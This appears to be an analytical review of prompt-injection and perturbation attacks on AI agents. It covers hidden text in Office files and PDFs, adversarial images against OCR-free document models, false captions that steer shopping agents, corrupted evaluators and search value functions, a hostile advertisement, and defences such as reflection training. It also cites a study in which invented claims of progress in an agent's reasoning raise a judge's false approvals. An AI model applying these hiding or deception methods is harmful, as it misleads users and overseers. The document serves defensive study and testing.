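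Li tried each file ten times on each of eight systems. Four were chat assistants (Gemini, Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude) and four were coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot CLI and Antigravity). An attack succeeded if the system gave the attacker's version without mentioning any discrepancy. Attacks succeeded in 64% of the 400 trials, with rates of 75% for the chat assistants and 54% for the coding agents. Every system failed all ten trials of at least one attack.

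How a system read the file mattered more than which company made its model. The attacks misled the Claude chat assistant in 80% of trials but Claude Code in 24%, and Gemini in 100% but Antigravity, another Google product, in 22%. Claude Code and Antigravity often unpacked the file and inspected its parts, while Codex and Copilot CLI relied on standard extraction and failed more than 80% of the time. These percentages come from repeated trials with very few documents, so they are a better measure of how consistently each system handled those files than of its risk across all files.

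A wrong answer could still have come from faulty reasoning, so Li ran a controlled experiment. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 each received only extracted text and a neutral question, such as the total due on an invoice. The text came either from an attacked file or from a clean file with the same visible content. The experiment covered every attack except slide order, which depends on the choice of extractor. All three models gave the attacker's version in all ten trials of each attack when the text came from the attacked file, and they always answered correctly when it came from the clean file.

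Only the extracted text differed, so the extraction caused the errors. Better reasoning wouldn't necessarily have helped. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the inflated total against the individual items, but the extractor had inflated those by the same factor, so they still added up to the total.

These mismatches also occur without an attacker. Li examined 2,229 real files and found that 7% of the spreadsheets had number formats that materially change the displayed value. 71% of the presentations had speaker notes, which many extractors include but a slide show hides. A filter that rejected every file with such features would block many ordinary files.

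Developers can check their own extractor by placing a different marker word in every part of a file that can hold text, such as footers, hidden rows and image descriptions. The markers in the output show what the extractor includes, and comparing them with the displayed page shows what it adds or leaves out. Li tested ten popular extractors this way and found 19 places where at least one returned text that a person couldn't see, and 12 where at least one dropped visible text.

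Li's proposed defence, Prism, uses the file format's rules to work out what an Office program would display. It recovered the visible content of 28 further attack documents, which varied the wording, values and hiding places. Prism processes most Word documents and spreadsheets in about half a millisecond, but it has to render slides to find their reading order, which takes about 12 seconds. Text in a font too small to see still got past the fast part of the system.

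### Detecting hidden instructions in PDFs

PDFs can also contain text that a reader never sees, such as white text or text placed outside the page. Converting the file to plain text removes the evidence that someone hid the words. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, July 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether a detector does better if it examines the file before extraction. It uses 29,322 generated PDFs, a third of which contain hidden instructions.

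PromptGuard, a classifier that received only the extracted text, found about 25% of the attacks in the test set. A detector that combined the text with features of the file, such as the position and colour of the words, missed two of 973 attacks. It raised false alarms on 78 of 1,946 harmless files, or 4%. At that rate, if one PDF in 1,000 were malicious, a developer would see about 40 false alarms for each real attack.

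A third detector had a perfect score using only words from the extracted text, but Thienpreecha and Subramanian rejected the result because the detector relied partly on phrases left by their own generator. The combined detector was tested on synthetic, single-page documents. It did worse than chance at telling attacked files from matched harmless ones when the attack spelled out its message in an acrostic, a hiding method it hadn't seen in training. The benchmark doesn't cover systems that use only OCR, or attackers who adapt to the detector.

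Detecting instructions also wouldn't stop most of what Li describes. A false total or a missing pressure limit gives the agent no command, and the number that reaches the model is an ordinary part of the file.

### Does removing OCR solve the problem?

A developer could instead give the page image to a model that answers questions about it directly, but attackers can perturb that image too. *Counterfeit Answers* (Pintore, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on Pix2Struct and Donut, two small document models that use no OCR. The attacker knew the model's parameters and the exact question, and tried to make the model give a chosen answer. With noise across the whole invoice, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time on Pix2Struct and just under 80% on Donut. When the attacker could change only a small square in one corner, the success rate stayed near 100% for Pix2Struct but fell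 below 20% for Donut.

Controlling several answers at once was harder. With two questions, success on Donut was already close to zero, and on Pix2Struct it declined gradually as the number of questions rose. The chosen answers were stock phrases such as "No Answer". Pintore and colleagues expect the method to work for any text, including a false amount, but didn't test that. An automated system that asks the same question about every invoice would be the easiest target, because an attacker might learn or guess the wording.

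Larger models are also vulnerable to corruption. Han, Dang and colleagues tested their watermark attack on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5 without knowing which questions the models would be asked. Qwen2.5-VL gave wrong or missing answers to 96.8% of the questions it had answered correctly on the clean pages, and InternVL2.5 to 71.9%. With an ordinary watermark, the figures were 4.0% and 8.9%. Volunteers judged about 98% of the attacked pages fully readable. The attacker again had white-box access, here to the part of the model that processes images, but could not control what the wrong answers would be.

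Removing OCR therefore doesn't prevent perturbation attacks, and a model that reads images directly may also pick up faint text. Removing it can help when a file's stored text differs from what the page displays, because the model then works from the displayed page. Li found an example in Notion, a document application that lets users choose the model. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered from extracted text and failed in every trial, while Grok 4.6 also had a model read the displayed page and resisted all five attacks. An extractor that reads stored characters is vulnerable to these mismatches, but image noise can't mislead it because it never processes an image. Which method is safer depends on whether the likely attacker controls a picture or a file.

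### Evidence from complete agents

Wu and colleagues measured both the false captions and the resulting actions in the same agents, which makes the evidence on captioners stronger in this respect than the evidence on OCR. None of the OCR perturbation studies described here measured what a web agent did with the altered text, so their success rates can be compared with the share of captions hijacked but can't be read as rates of wrong purchases.

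Brave and Trail of Bits demonstrated hidden-text attacks on real products but reported no rates, and the 4% from Zhao and colleagues comes from images that the models read without a separate OCR tool. The evidence on Office files is the most complete, because it covers both the extracted text and the final answers of working products. However, in those tests the systems mostly summarised documents or answered questions, and made no purchases or payments.

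Li's models accepted false text every time, while attacks that misstated a fact in a caption succeeded in only 48% of tasks with GPT-4o. One likely reason is that GPT-4o also had a screenshot that contradicted the caption, while Li's models had only the text. A developer can test this by inserting a false price or date into the extracted text and running the same task with and without the page image.

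## Testing evaluators and value functions

Evaluators and value functions read much of the same page content as the core model, but they never click or type. An attacker who corrupts one of them can influence only whether the agent accepts an attempt or tries again, or which of the core model's proposed actions it takes. Wu and colleagues measured this influence in GPT-4o agents, though some of the differences they found are small enough to be due to chance.

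### How the two agents work

The reflexion agent follows *Reflexion* (2023), which divides the work between three models. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model uses the score and the record of the attempt to write advice. The actor reads this advice before trying again, and the loop continues until the evaluator accepts an attempt.

Wu and colleagues used the version that Pan and colleagues built for web agents, and allowed at most two attempts. If the evaluator accepts the first attempt, the run ends. Otherwise, the evaluator also writes the reflection, and the result of the second attempt is final.

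The tree-search agent compares actions before it commits to one. In the original design by Koh and colleagues, the core model answers the same prompt 20 times, and the program keeps the actions that appear most often. It tries each of these on the site, and the value function scores the resulting page. The score is the average of 20 GPT-4o judgments of whether the agent has succeeded (1 point), is on the way to success (0.5) or has failed (0). The program then goes back to the page with the highest score.

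Wu and colleagues tested a small version of this search, with three proposed actions and one step of lookahead. When Koh and colleagues tried that size on 200 ordinary tasks, the success rate rose from 24.5% to 26.0%, a gain of three tasks. With five proposed actions and five steps of lookahead, it reached 37.0%. The security results therefore come from a search that only slightly improved success on ordinary tasks, and a larger one might behave differently.

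### Four conditions

A tester who compares only an attacked agent with an evaluator and an attacked agent without one can't tell whether the evaluator resisted the attack or never received it. Wu and colleagues' mix of clean and false captions separates these cases:

| Core model's caption | Caption for the evaluator or value function | ASR, reflexion | ASR, tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | Component absent | 31% | 31% |
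| False | Clean | 25% | 26% |
| Clean | False | 8% | 8% |
| False | False | 36% | 38% |

Each condition corresponds to a different design. If the evaluator and the core model share a captioner, a false caption reaches both, so the last row applies. The second row applies only if the evaluator has a source of information that the same photo doesn't corrupt. The third could occur if the core model reads the screenshot correctly while a cheaper evaluator relies on captions.

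The third row also shows that an attacker can sometimes succeed without misleading the core model about the product. Wu and colleagues conclude that the evaluator was harder to attack than the core model, since 8% is well below 31%, but they expect stronger attacks could change this.

### Where the reflexion figures come from

The final ASR combines hijacked attempts that the evaluator accepts with those that occur on the second attempt. A hijacked attempt here is one that achieves the attacker's goal. The breakdown, as a share of all tasks, is:

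| Outcome | Clean evaluator | Attacked evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt hijacked | 31% | 31% |
| Hijacked first attempt accepted | 18% | 21% |
| Hijacked first attempt rejected | 13% | 10% |
| Other first attempt rejected | 14% | 20% |
| Second attempt hijacked | 7% | 15% |
| Final ASR | 25% | 36% |

The total is 25 points with a clean evaluator (18 accepted at the first attempt and 7 from the second) and 36 with an attacked evaluator (21 and 15).

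An evaluator lowers the attack success rate (ASR) if it rejects more hijacked attempts than the retries produce. The clean evaluator rejected hijacked attempts in 13% of tasks, and the attack succeeded on a retry in 7%, for a net ASR reduction of six points. The attacked evaluator rejected hijacked attempts in only 10% of tasks, and the attack succeeded on a retry in 15%, for a net increase of five points. Most of the difference between the two agents comes from the retries, which a tester will miss by recording only the evaluator's verdicts.

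Retrying was risky even when the evaluator had accurate captions. The agent made a second attempt in 27% of tasks, and the attacker succeeded in about a quarter of those attempts (7 / 27), not far below the 31% for first attempts. The core model still received the false caption when it returned to the page. When the evaluator was also attacked, the attacker succeeded in half of the second attempts (15 / 30).

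The evaluator's written feedback explains part of this increase. The clean evaluator wrote no harmful reflections (ones that point to the attacker's goal), while the attacked evaluator wrote one in 6% of tasks. Those reflections can account for at most 6 of the 15 points from second attempts. The other 9 or more must have come from retries in which the caption pointed to the attacker's goal but the feedback didn't.

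When the attack reached only the evaluator, harmful reflections appeared in 9% of tasks and the ASR was 8%. The core model had clean captions, so its first attempts should rarely have achieved the attacker's goal. If they never did, GPT-4o acted on almost every harmful reflection (8 / 9), whereas it acted on only about a third of hijacked captions. A likely reason is that the core model receives the reflection as advice on how to complete the task, while a caption is one detail among many on the page. The estimate rests on fewer than 20 tasks, but it suggests that testers should measure separately how readily the core model follows false feedback.

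Attacking both components produced fewer harmful reflections (6%) than attacking the evaluator alone (9%). In the joint attack, 31% of first attempts had already achieved the attacker's goal, so the evaluator could redirect only the remaining 69%. Six out of 69 is also about 9%, so the attacked evaluator may have been equally easy to mislead in both conditions.

### Approving a bad action

An evaluator can help the attacker by accepting a hijacked attempt. The clean evaluator, which had accurate captions, accepted 58% of these attempts (18 / 31), and the attacked evaluator accepted 68% (21 / 31). The clean evaluator's high acceptance rate is a larger problem than the increase caused by the attack.

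Some of these approvals may have been correct, because the evaluator checks only whether the agent has met the user's goal, and some of the attacker's goals don't prevent that. If the user wants to comment on a forum post and the agent also upvotes it for the attacker, the evaluator can correctly report that the comment is there. Detecting the upvote requires a separate check for side effects, such as the one in Rosset and colleagues' verifier.

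The attack can also reach a clean evaluator through the core model's account of its own work. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tests this on 800 records of web agents, rewriting the agents' reasoning but leaving their actions and screenshots unchanged. Nine vision-language models then judged the edited records. Invented claims of progress raised GPT-4o's rate of false approvals by 20 to 30 percentage points. These claims had more effect than changes of tone, though confident wording alone also made approval more likely.

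Warning the judge about unreliable reasoning reduced the increase in false approvals from 27 to 18 percentage points for GPT-4o, and from 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini. Some of the defences also made judges less likely to recognise real successes. Judges with similar accuracy on the original records differed widely in how easily the rewritten reasoning misled them, so an ordinary accuracy test is a poor guide to how well a judge resists attack.

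A seller can't rewrite an agent's reasoning directly, and the experiment doesn't measure how often a perturbed photo would have the same effect. But a false caption will probably lead the core model to write that it has found a red blanket. An evaluator that reads this reasoning then receives the seller's false claim, even if its own caption is accurate. A developer can test for this by running the evaluator on the same hijacked attempts with and without the core model's reasoning.

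Newer models have a related weakness when they review misleading evidence. In *VisualMontage*, Hu, Wei and colleagues (2026) built social-media feeds from authentic images, most with accurate captions, choosing and ordering the images to suggest a false account of an event. Six commercial models, all versions of GPT-5.6, GPT-6 or Claude 5.5, accepted the false claim in 62% of trials on average, compared with about 8% when they viewed frames from across the whole video.

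Hu and colleagues then had another model review the feed, either alone or with the first model's conclusion. The ASR after review was still between 35.3% and 76.7%, depending on the configuration. These experiments involved no purchases and no perturbed pixels, so the rates don't carry over to a shopping agent. They show that review by a second model offers limited protection if both rely on the same misleading evidence, even with models from 2026.

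### Rejecting a good action

An attacked evaluator can also steer the agent away from a correct choice. Suppose the agent has chosen the cheapest red blanket, but a false caption describes a malicious seller's cheaper blue blanket as red. The evaluator concludes that the agent missed a better offer and recommends the seller's listing. The core model then tries again using that advice.

In the joint attack, in 20% of all tasks the evaluator rejected a first attempt that hadn't been hijacked, up from 14% with clean captions. Not all of these rejections were mistakes, because the agent may have failed at the user's task for reasons unrelated to the attack. Without an attack, GPT-4o with captions completed only 74% of the user's tasks.

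In a preliminary study without an attacker, Pan and colleagues found that needless rejections hurt the agent more than false approvals did. A retry after a successful attempt nearly always failed, while a false approval only meant that a failed attempt went uncorrected. That reasoning holds when failures are accidental, but under attack a false approval can leave a fraudulent purchase in place. A developer who makes the evaluator more lenient to avoid needless retries may therefore let more hijacked attempts through.

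A correct verdict can also come with bad advice. Pan and colleagues found that the evaluator's reasoning was wrong in about 10% of the cases where its verdict was right. If the evaluator rejects the blue blanket because of its price and doesn't mention the colour, the core model may look for another cheap blanket and still rely on the false caption. The tester should therefore save both the verdict and the reflection, and check whether following the reflection would help the user or the attacker.

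### Selecting a harmful proposal

Search gives the attacker more chances, because a harmful action only has to be among the core model's proposals, even if it isn't the first choice. A corrupted value function can then give it the highest score.

Suppose the core model makes three independent proposals, each with a 10% chance of being harmful. The chance that at least one is harmful is

1 − (1 − 0.1)³ = 27.1%

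Without search, the agent would take a harmful action 10% of the time. With search, the result depends on the value function:

| Value function | Chance of a harmful action |
|---|---|
| Always prefers a harmless proposal if there is one | 0.1% |
| Chooses at random | 10% |
| Always prefers a harmful proposal if there is one | 27.1% |

With five proposals, the worst case rises to 41%. The same three proposals can therefore make the agent much safer or much less safe, and the agent makes this choice at each step.

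The 27.1% is only an illustration, because the proposals in Koh and colleagues' agent aren't independent. The program collects 20 answers and keeps the most common distinct actions. If a harmful action has a 10% chance of appearing in each answer, it has an 88% chance of appearing at least once in 20. It may well be among the top three if the core model gives the same sensible answer most of the time and rarely proposes anything else. Because the program removes duplicates, it can give an action that the core model seldom proposes the same weight as the most common one.

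When Wu and colleagues attacked only the value function, the core model had clean captions, but the search still produced some harmful actions, and the value function's choices led to an attack success rate of 8%. When they attacked both components, harmful proposals were more common and the success rate rose to 38%.

Averaging several judgements doesn't protect the value function from a false caption. In Koh and colleagues' larger search, averaging 20 judgements instead of using one raised the user's success rate from 28.5% to 37.0%, because random errors partly cancel out. But a false caption is part of the input to all 20 judgements and can bias them in the same direction, so close agreement between them doesn't show that the score is reliable.

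A low score may also come too late to prevent harm, because the search carries out a proposed action before scoring the resulting page. Koh and colleagues warn that actions such as placing an order are hard to undo. Unlike a real shop, a benchmark can reset the site after each trial, so the 26% for a clean value function could understate the harm on a live site if some of the rejected actions had already taken effect.

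Wu and colleagues infer from the 8% result that more exploration gives an attacker more opportunities. That is plausible, but they tested only one size of search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), however, reports that programs playing the board game Go became harder to exploit as they searched more, although an attacker still won 95.7% of games against one that examined 4,096 positions per move. A Go program always has an accurate record of the board, so looking further ahead can expose a mistake, whereas an agent that looks further ahead on a shopping site may only meet the same false caption again. To find out which effect is stronger, a tester would have to vary the number of proposals and steps while keeping the attack and the tasks the same.

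### Could the differences be due to chance?

Wu and colleagues give no separate task counts for these experiments, so each figure presumably covers all 200 tasks in VWA-Adv. If so, the ASR of 31% represents 62 tasks, and the changes of five to seven percentage points represent 10 to 14.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to calculate the uncertainty. For a success rate p measured on n tasks, the standard error is

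SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

This gives 3.3 percentage points for an ASR of 31% and 3.4 for an ASR of 36%. If the two rates came from independent samples, the standard error of their difference would be √(3.3² + 3.4²) = 4.7 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about nine points, so a five-point difference is well within sampling error. The same calculation for each comparison gives:

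| Comparison | Change in ASR (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean evaluator and no evaluator | −6 | −15 to +3 |
| Attacked evaluator and no evaluator | +5 | −4 to +14 |
| Attacked evaluator and clean evaluator | +11 | +2 to +20 |
| Clean value function and no search | −5 | −14 to +4 |
| Attacked value function and no search | +7 | −2 to +16 |
| Attacked value function and clean value function | +12 | +3 to +21 |

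The two intervals that exclude zero compare an attacked component with a clean one. They are fairly good evidence that protecting an evaluator or value function from the attack matters, but there is weaker evidence on whether adding an attacked one is worse than having none.

The right comparison for the 8% results is a clean baseline, because the core model wasn't under attack. The attack success rate (ASR) in that baseline is probably close to zero, since Wu and colleagues chose goals that differ from the user's. The interval around 8% runs from about 4% to 12%, so the effect is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

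Wu and colleagues also report the changes as relative percentages, but inconsistently. The paper's abstract gives a 15% increase for the attacked evaluator, while the introduction gives 20%. The introduction gives a 23% reduction from a clean evaluator, while the workshop version's abstract gives 22%. The absolute rates give a 16% increase (36 / 31) and a 19% reduction (25 / 31) for the evaluator, and a 23% increase and a 16% reduction for the value function. Rounding may explain some of the discrepancies, but the absolute rates are safer to use.

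### What a paired test would add

The intervals above don't account for the agents having worked on the same tasks. In such cases, Miller recommends comparing results task by task, which removes the variation caused by some tasks being easier to hijack than others.

For success-or-failure outcomes, the usual method is McNemar's test, which ignores every task on which the two agents had the same outcome. Let b be the number of tasks hijacked only with the evaluator, and c the number hijacked only without it. If the evaluator made no difference, each of these b + c tasks would be equally likely to count toward b or c. The p-value is the chance, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

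Wu and colleagues don't report b and c, but their breakdown of the reflexion results limits the possible values. Suppose there were 200 tasks and the agent's first attempts matched the runs without an evaluator, as the identical 31% suggests. The attacked evaluator would then have rejected 20 hijacked attempts, and 30 second attempts would have achieved the attacker's goal. Some of those 30 may have followed first attempts that were also hijacked. The more such repeats there were, the fewer outcomes the evaluator changed. The clean evaluator would have rejected 26 hijacked attempts, and 14 second attempts would have achieved the attacker's goal.

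| Repeated hijacks | Attacked evaluator | Clean evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| None | b = 30, c = 20, p = 0.20 | b = 14, c = 26, p = 0.08 |
| As many as possible | b = 10, c = 0, p = 0.002 | b = 0, c = 12, p = 0.0005 |

For the clean evaluator, the reduction is significant at the 5% level if at least five of the 14 hijacked second attempts repeated a hijack from the first attempt. That seems likely, since the core model received the same false caption both times. For the attacked evaluator, the increase is significant only if at least 15 of the 20 rejected hijacks happened again, which is harder to judge. The paired evidence is therefore stronger for the benefit of a clean evaluator than for the harm from an attacked one. Wu and colleagues give no comparable breakdown for tree search.

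The missing results would be easy to report, but repeating the experiment takes some work. Wu and colleagues published their code with the perturbed images and instructions for running agents with and without captions. The instructions include no commands for the reflexion or tree-search agents, so a tester would have to set those up separately.

A new experiment with independent samples would also need about 1,400 tasks per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 31% to 36%. With paired results, the number depends on how many tasks have different outcomes with and without the evaluator. If 15% do, about 470 tasks are enough.

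These calculations assume the tasks are independent. Miller found that standard errors on one reading test tripled once the analysis accounted for questions that shared a passage. An agent test could have the same problem if tasks share a product photo or a type of attacker goal, so the tester should group those tasks in the analysis.

Running each task several times reduces the effect of random variation in the agent's behaviour on the result. Wu and colleagues instead set the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, to zero. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so can also change the behaviour being tested. In one of Miller's examples, running each question twice cut the variance by a third, and running each four times cut it by half. The tester should average the runs for each task before comparing agents, because counting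 every run as a separate task would make the result look more certain than it is.

Repeated runs also provide a check on the method. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model, where any apparent difference must be noise. A tester can do the same by running the agent twice without an evaluator and comparing the results.

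Testing many designs also risks false findings. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free tool that calculates paired tests from task-level results and corrects for multiple comparisons. In a ranking of nine language models, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after the correction. A developer who tries several evaluators and keeps the one with the lowest ASR should apply a similar correction, or test the chosen evaluator again on new tasks.

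## Deciding whether to add reflection or search

In tests by Wu, Shah and colleagues, adding an evaluator cut the attack success rate from 31% to 25% when its captions were clean but raised it to 36% when they weren't. An attacked value function raised the rate to 38%. All of these figures come from GPT-4o agents on one benchmark. Other studies have tried reflection and search in different designs, but few attacked the evaluator itself.

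### Reflection in a team of agents

Zhou, Wu and colleagues attacked a team of agents that answers questions about photographs (*Hierarchical Attacks for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reasoning*, CVPR 2026). A master agent plans the work and hands parts of it to six others, which do jobs such as detecting objects. The researchers ran the team with three methods: ReAct, in which the agents alternate between reasoning and acting; Plan-and-Solve, in which they write a plan and then carry it out; and Reflexion, in which they review their work before settling on an answer.

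The paper's attack framework, HAM3, covers what the agents perceive, how they communicate and how they reason. Zhou and colleagues compared ten attacks on five core models, and counted an attack only on questions that the team had answered correctly without one. Some of the results were:

| Attack | Core model | ReAct | Plan-and-Solve | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False steps inserted into the reasoning | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.3% | 69.2% | 61.7% |
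| False steps inserted into the reasoning | GPT-4o | 65.0% | 48.7% | 52.2% |
| Instructions in the image | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.7% | 46.8% | 47.2% |
| Instructions in the image | GPT-4o | 41.8% | 29.5% | 43.0% |
| Instructions in the text | GPT-4o | 38.2% | 35.3% | 42.7% |

Reflexion had the lowest ASR in 41 of the 50 combinations of attack and core model. But five of the nine exceptions were for the attack through the image, the one closest to a seller's altered photo, where Plan-and-Solve had the lowest ASR with every core model. With GPT-4o, Reflexion's ASR on this attack was 1.2 percentage points higher than ReAct's. That gap is within sampling error even if each rate covers all of the roughly 3,600 questions the team could answer, so the safer reading is that reflection made no difference there.

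None of the ten attacks targeted the reflection step. The researchers inserted false steps into the agents' reasoning in general, and didn't separately corrupt a verdict or the advice for a second attempt. The altered image affected the whole team, so the experiment didn't test a clean evaluator either. Reflexion's good results therefore show how it performs against attacks designed for agents in general, and an attacker who adapts to it might do better. Some of the attacks also require abilities that a seller lacks, such as editing an agent's reasoning or the user's question.

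Without an attack, ReAct answered 58.99% of questions correctly, Plan-and-Solve 60.88% and Reflexion 61.35%. Plan-and-Solve, which does not use reflection, thus achieved most of Reflexion's improvement over ReAct. A planning agent is worth including in the comparison when a developer is considering an evaluator, since it may be just as accurate and has no second attempt for an attacker to exploit.

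### Search on a page with a hostile advertisement

*AdInject* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a search agent against an attacker who can only buy an advertisement and knows nothing about the agent or the user's request. The advertisement's text states that the agent must click a "Close AD" link to reach the content it needs, and the attack succeeds if the agent clicks.

The researchers used 72 VisualWebArena tasks and ran each experiment three times. The search agent, R-MCTS, combines tree search with reflection. All the agents below read the accessibility tree and a screenshot:

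| Agent | User's tasks completed, no attack | User's tasks completed, attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no search | 44.90% | 45.83% | 93.51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no search | 37.04% | 33.79% | 67.13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no search | 33.33% | 45.38% | 66.67% |
| GPT-4o with R-MCTS | 53.24% | 55.10% | 76.13% |

GPT-4o's ASR is 17 points lower with search, but the two figures can't show whether search helps because they measure different things. The simple agents' ASR is the share of tasks in which the agent clicked, while R-MCTS's is the share of search paths that led to a click. If a search explores four paths in every task and clicks the advertisement on three of them, its ASR is 75%, even though it clicked in every task. The result is still evidence that search doesn't prevent the attack.

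The click may also look like progress, because closing a pop-up clears the page. The simple GPT-4o agent completed about as many of the user's tasks with the advertisement as without it, so an evaluator that checks only whether the agent met the user's goal would have no grounds to reject the click. On a real site, the link could already have taken the agent to the attacker's page, even if the search later chose another path.

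Search raised the task completion rate by eight percentage points, or about six tasks out of 72. That gain is also uncertain, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's completion rate was 12 points higher with the hostile advertisement than without it, which is hard to explain except as random variation.

### Reflection trained into the core model

A developer can also train the core model to reflect as it writes, instead of adding a second model to judge it. This leaves the component graph unchanged, so the attacker gets no new route from the page, and the model can correct itself before the browser does anything. But the reflection uses the same input as the action, so a false caption reaches both.

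Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *REFLECTOR*, trained two small text-only models to resist jailbreaks that hide a harmful request inside a puzzle. These attacks work because the opening of the answer looks harmless, and the model reconstructs the request only as it goes along. The training has two stages. In the first, the researchers cut the model's harmful answer off at a random point and had GPT-5 write a reflection on what had gone wrong. The model then learned from examples that continue from the reflection to a refusal. In the second stage, the model wrote eight answers to each request, and reinforcement learning favoured those with the higher reward:

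| Final answer | With reflection | Without reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1.3 | 1 |
| Harmful | −0.3 | 0 |

The model gains by reflecting only if the reflection leads to a safe answer. On one puzzle attack, training raised Llama-3.1-8B's share of harmless answers from 10.04% to 92.31%, while prompting the untrained model to criticise itself gave only 15.00%. The first training stage alone reached 88.16%. When the researchers blocked the special marker that introduces a reflection, the rate fell only to 90.76%, so the defence doesn't depend on that marker.

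In *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to prompt injection. They took records of agents completing tasks with text-based tools and inserted malicious instructions into some of the tools' output. At each step, they sampled three actions from the model they were training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote an explanation of why the correct action was better than the sampled ones and what harm the unsafe ones might do. The model learned to write this kind of reasoning and then take the correct action.

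On AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark with tasks such as banking and travel booking, the ASR fell from 7.59% to 1.26% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 16.97% to 1.05% for Qwen3-8B. In a harder test, the researchers trained an attacker against each model, and the trained Qwen3-8B ended with an ASR of 17.0%. A version trained without the comparison with the model's own actions ended at 65.0%, although it still learned to restate the user's goal and point out the injection. The model seems to have benefited more from learning from its own mistakes than from learning to recognise an attack.

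The defence had mixed effects on ordinary work. Without an attack, the trained Llama model completed 37.11% of tasks, up from 27.84%, but Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 60.82% to 51.55%, a drop of about one-seventh.

Neither study involved images or trained a web agent. The methods also teach a model to detect things that a false description lacks. Ma and colleagues' model learned to detect when its own answer was becoming harmful, but ordering a blanket isn't harmful. The model in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* learned to detect instructions that the user didn't give, but a caption that calls a blue blanket red contains none. Reflection can reveal that error only if the model has other evidence about the colour.

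### Whether more reasoning helps

Switching off the trained Qwen model's written reasoning raised its ASR on AgentDojo from 1.05% to 14.33%. Letting any model reason for longer might therefore make it safer, without extra training or components. OpenAI researchers argued for this in January 2025, and a reply that July narrowed the claim.

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) varied how long OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini could reason before answering. In one test, the model answered a question using a web page in which the researchers had inserted instructions to output a particular word. The attack success rate fell to zero in most settings as reasoning increased. People who attacked o1-preview by hand needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest.

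The paper sets out four conditions for a safe response. The model must be able to tell instructions from data, a rule must exist for what to do, the model must have access to the rule, and it must apply the rule correctly to the case. Longer reasoning helps only with the last condition. When the rule was ambiguous, as with requests for information that has both harmless and harmful uses, attackers succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning.

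Zaremba and colleagues also found two ways reasoning can fail. An attacker can get a model to reason less, which worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. A model can also get stuck in unproductive reasoning. At all but the lowest setting, the attack succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in a typical case. Developers should therefore not take an unusually long chain of reasoning as evidence that the model checked its answer carefully.

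The July reply, *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), tested 12 open-weight models and confirmed that more reasoning helps against prompt injection when only the final answer counts. Among them, QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of injected instructions with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. The prompt explicitly told the model not to follow instructions in the data, so it had a clear rule to apply.

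The result reversed when the researchers counted malicious text anywhere in the reasoning. Another model, R1-Qwen-14B, went from about 90% safe to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. If each token has at least a small chance p of being malicious, the chance that at least one of L tokens is malicious is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

If each reasoning token independently has a one in 10,000 chance of being malicious, the chance of at least one malicious token is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. This explains why longer reasoning contains more malicious text, but the text may do no harm, as when a model quotes an injected instruction in order to reject it. Wu, Xiang and colleagues accept that exposed reasoning matters less for prompt injection, because the attacker usually wants to change the final output.

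Longer reasoning can make a model less safe if the model can act while it reasons. When the researchers let models write simulated tool calls inside their reasoning, one model's resistance to unsafe calls fell from 100% to about 87% as the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. This evidence is preliminary because the tools weren't real. The two papers are compatible, since more reasoning helps a model that thinks first and acts once, but can harm one that acts along the way. Tree search on a live website resembles the second case, because the agent tries actions on the site before choosing between them.

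Perturbed images are a harder case. Zaremba and colleagues asked a version of o1 that accepts images to classify 200 pictures that other researchers had perturbed to fool a different model. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, point out that the ASR fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown. They suspected that a model can't reason its way out of an image it has misread from the start. To test this, they used the same pictures on three related models, two of which had adversarial training, meaning that they had learned from perturbed images. The share of attacked pictures each model classified correctly was:

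| Model | Adversarial training | Immediate answer | Answer after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-1.5 | Light | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-1.5 | Heavy | 62.0% | 73.0% |

McDonald and colleagues slightly overstate their conclusion that reasoning helps only models with adversarial training. LLaVA-1.5, which lacks that training, also improved by 6.5 points, although the gain missed their strict threshold for significance (p = 0.042, against a threshold of 0.01). Two much larger models without adversarial training gained five points and half a point. Light adversarial training alone added 18 points, more than reasoning added to any of the models. However, it lowers performance on clean pictures, where LLaVA-1.5 reached 82.0% with reasoning and the two adversarially trained models reached just over 70%.

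More reasoning is thus most useful against the blanket seller's photo if the photo makes the captioner write a command and the core model has a clear rule against obeying commands on web pages. It is much less useful if the photo changes what the model perceives. The experiments used fixed images, so an attacker who knew how the model reasons might succeed more often.

### Making the decision

Whether to add an evaluator depends on what it reads, whether an attacker can influence that input, what happens after it rejects something, and how much it improves performance on ordinary tasks.

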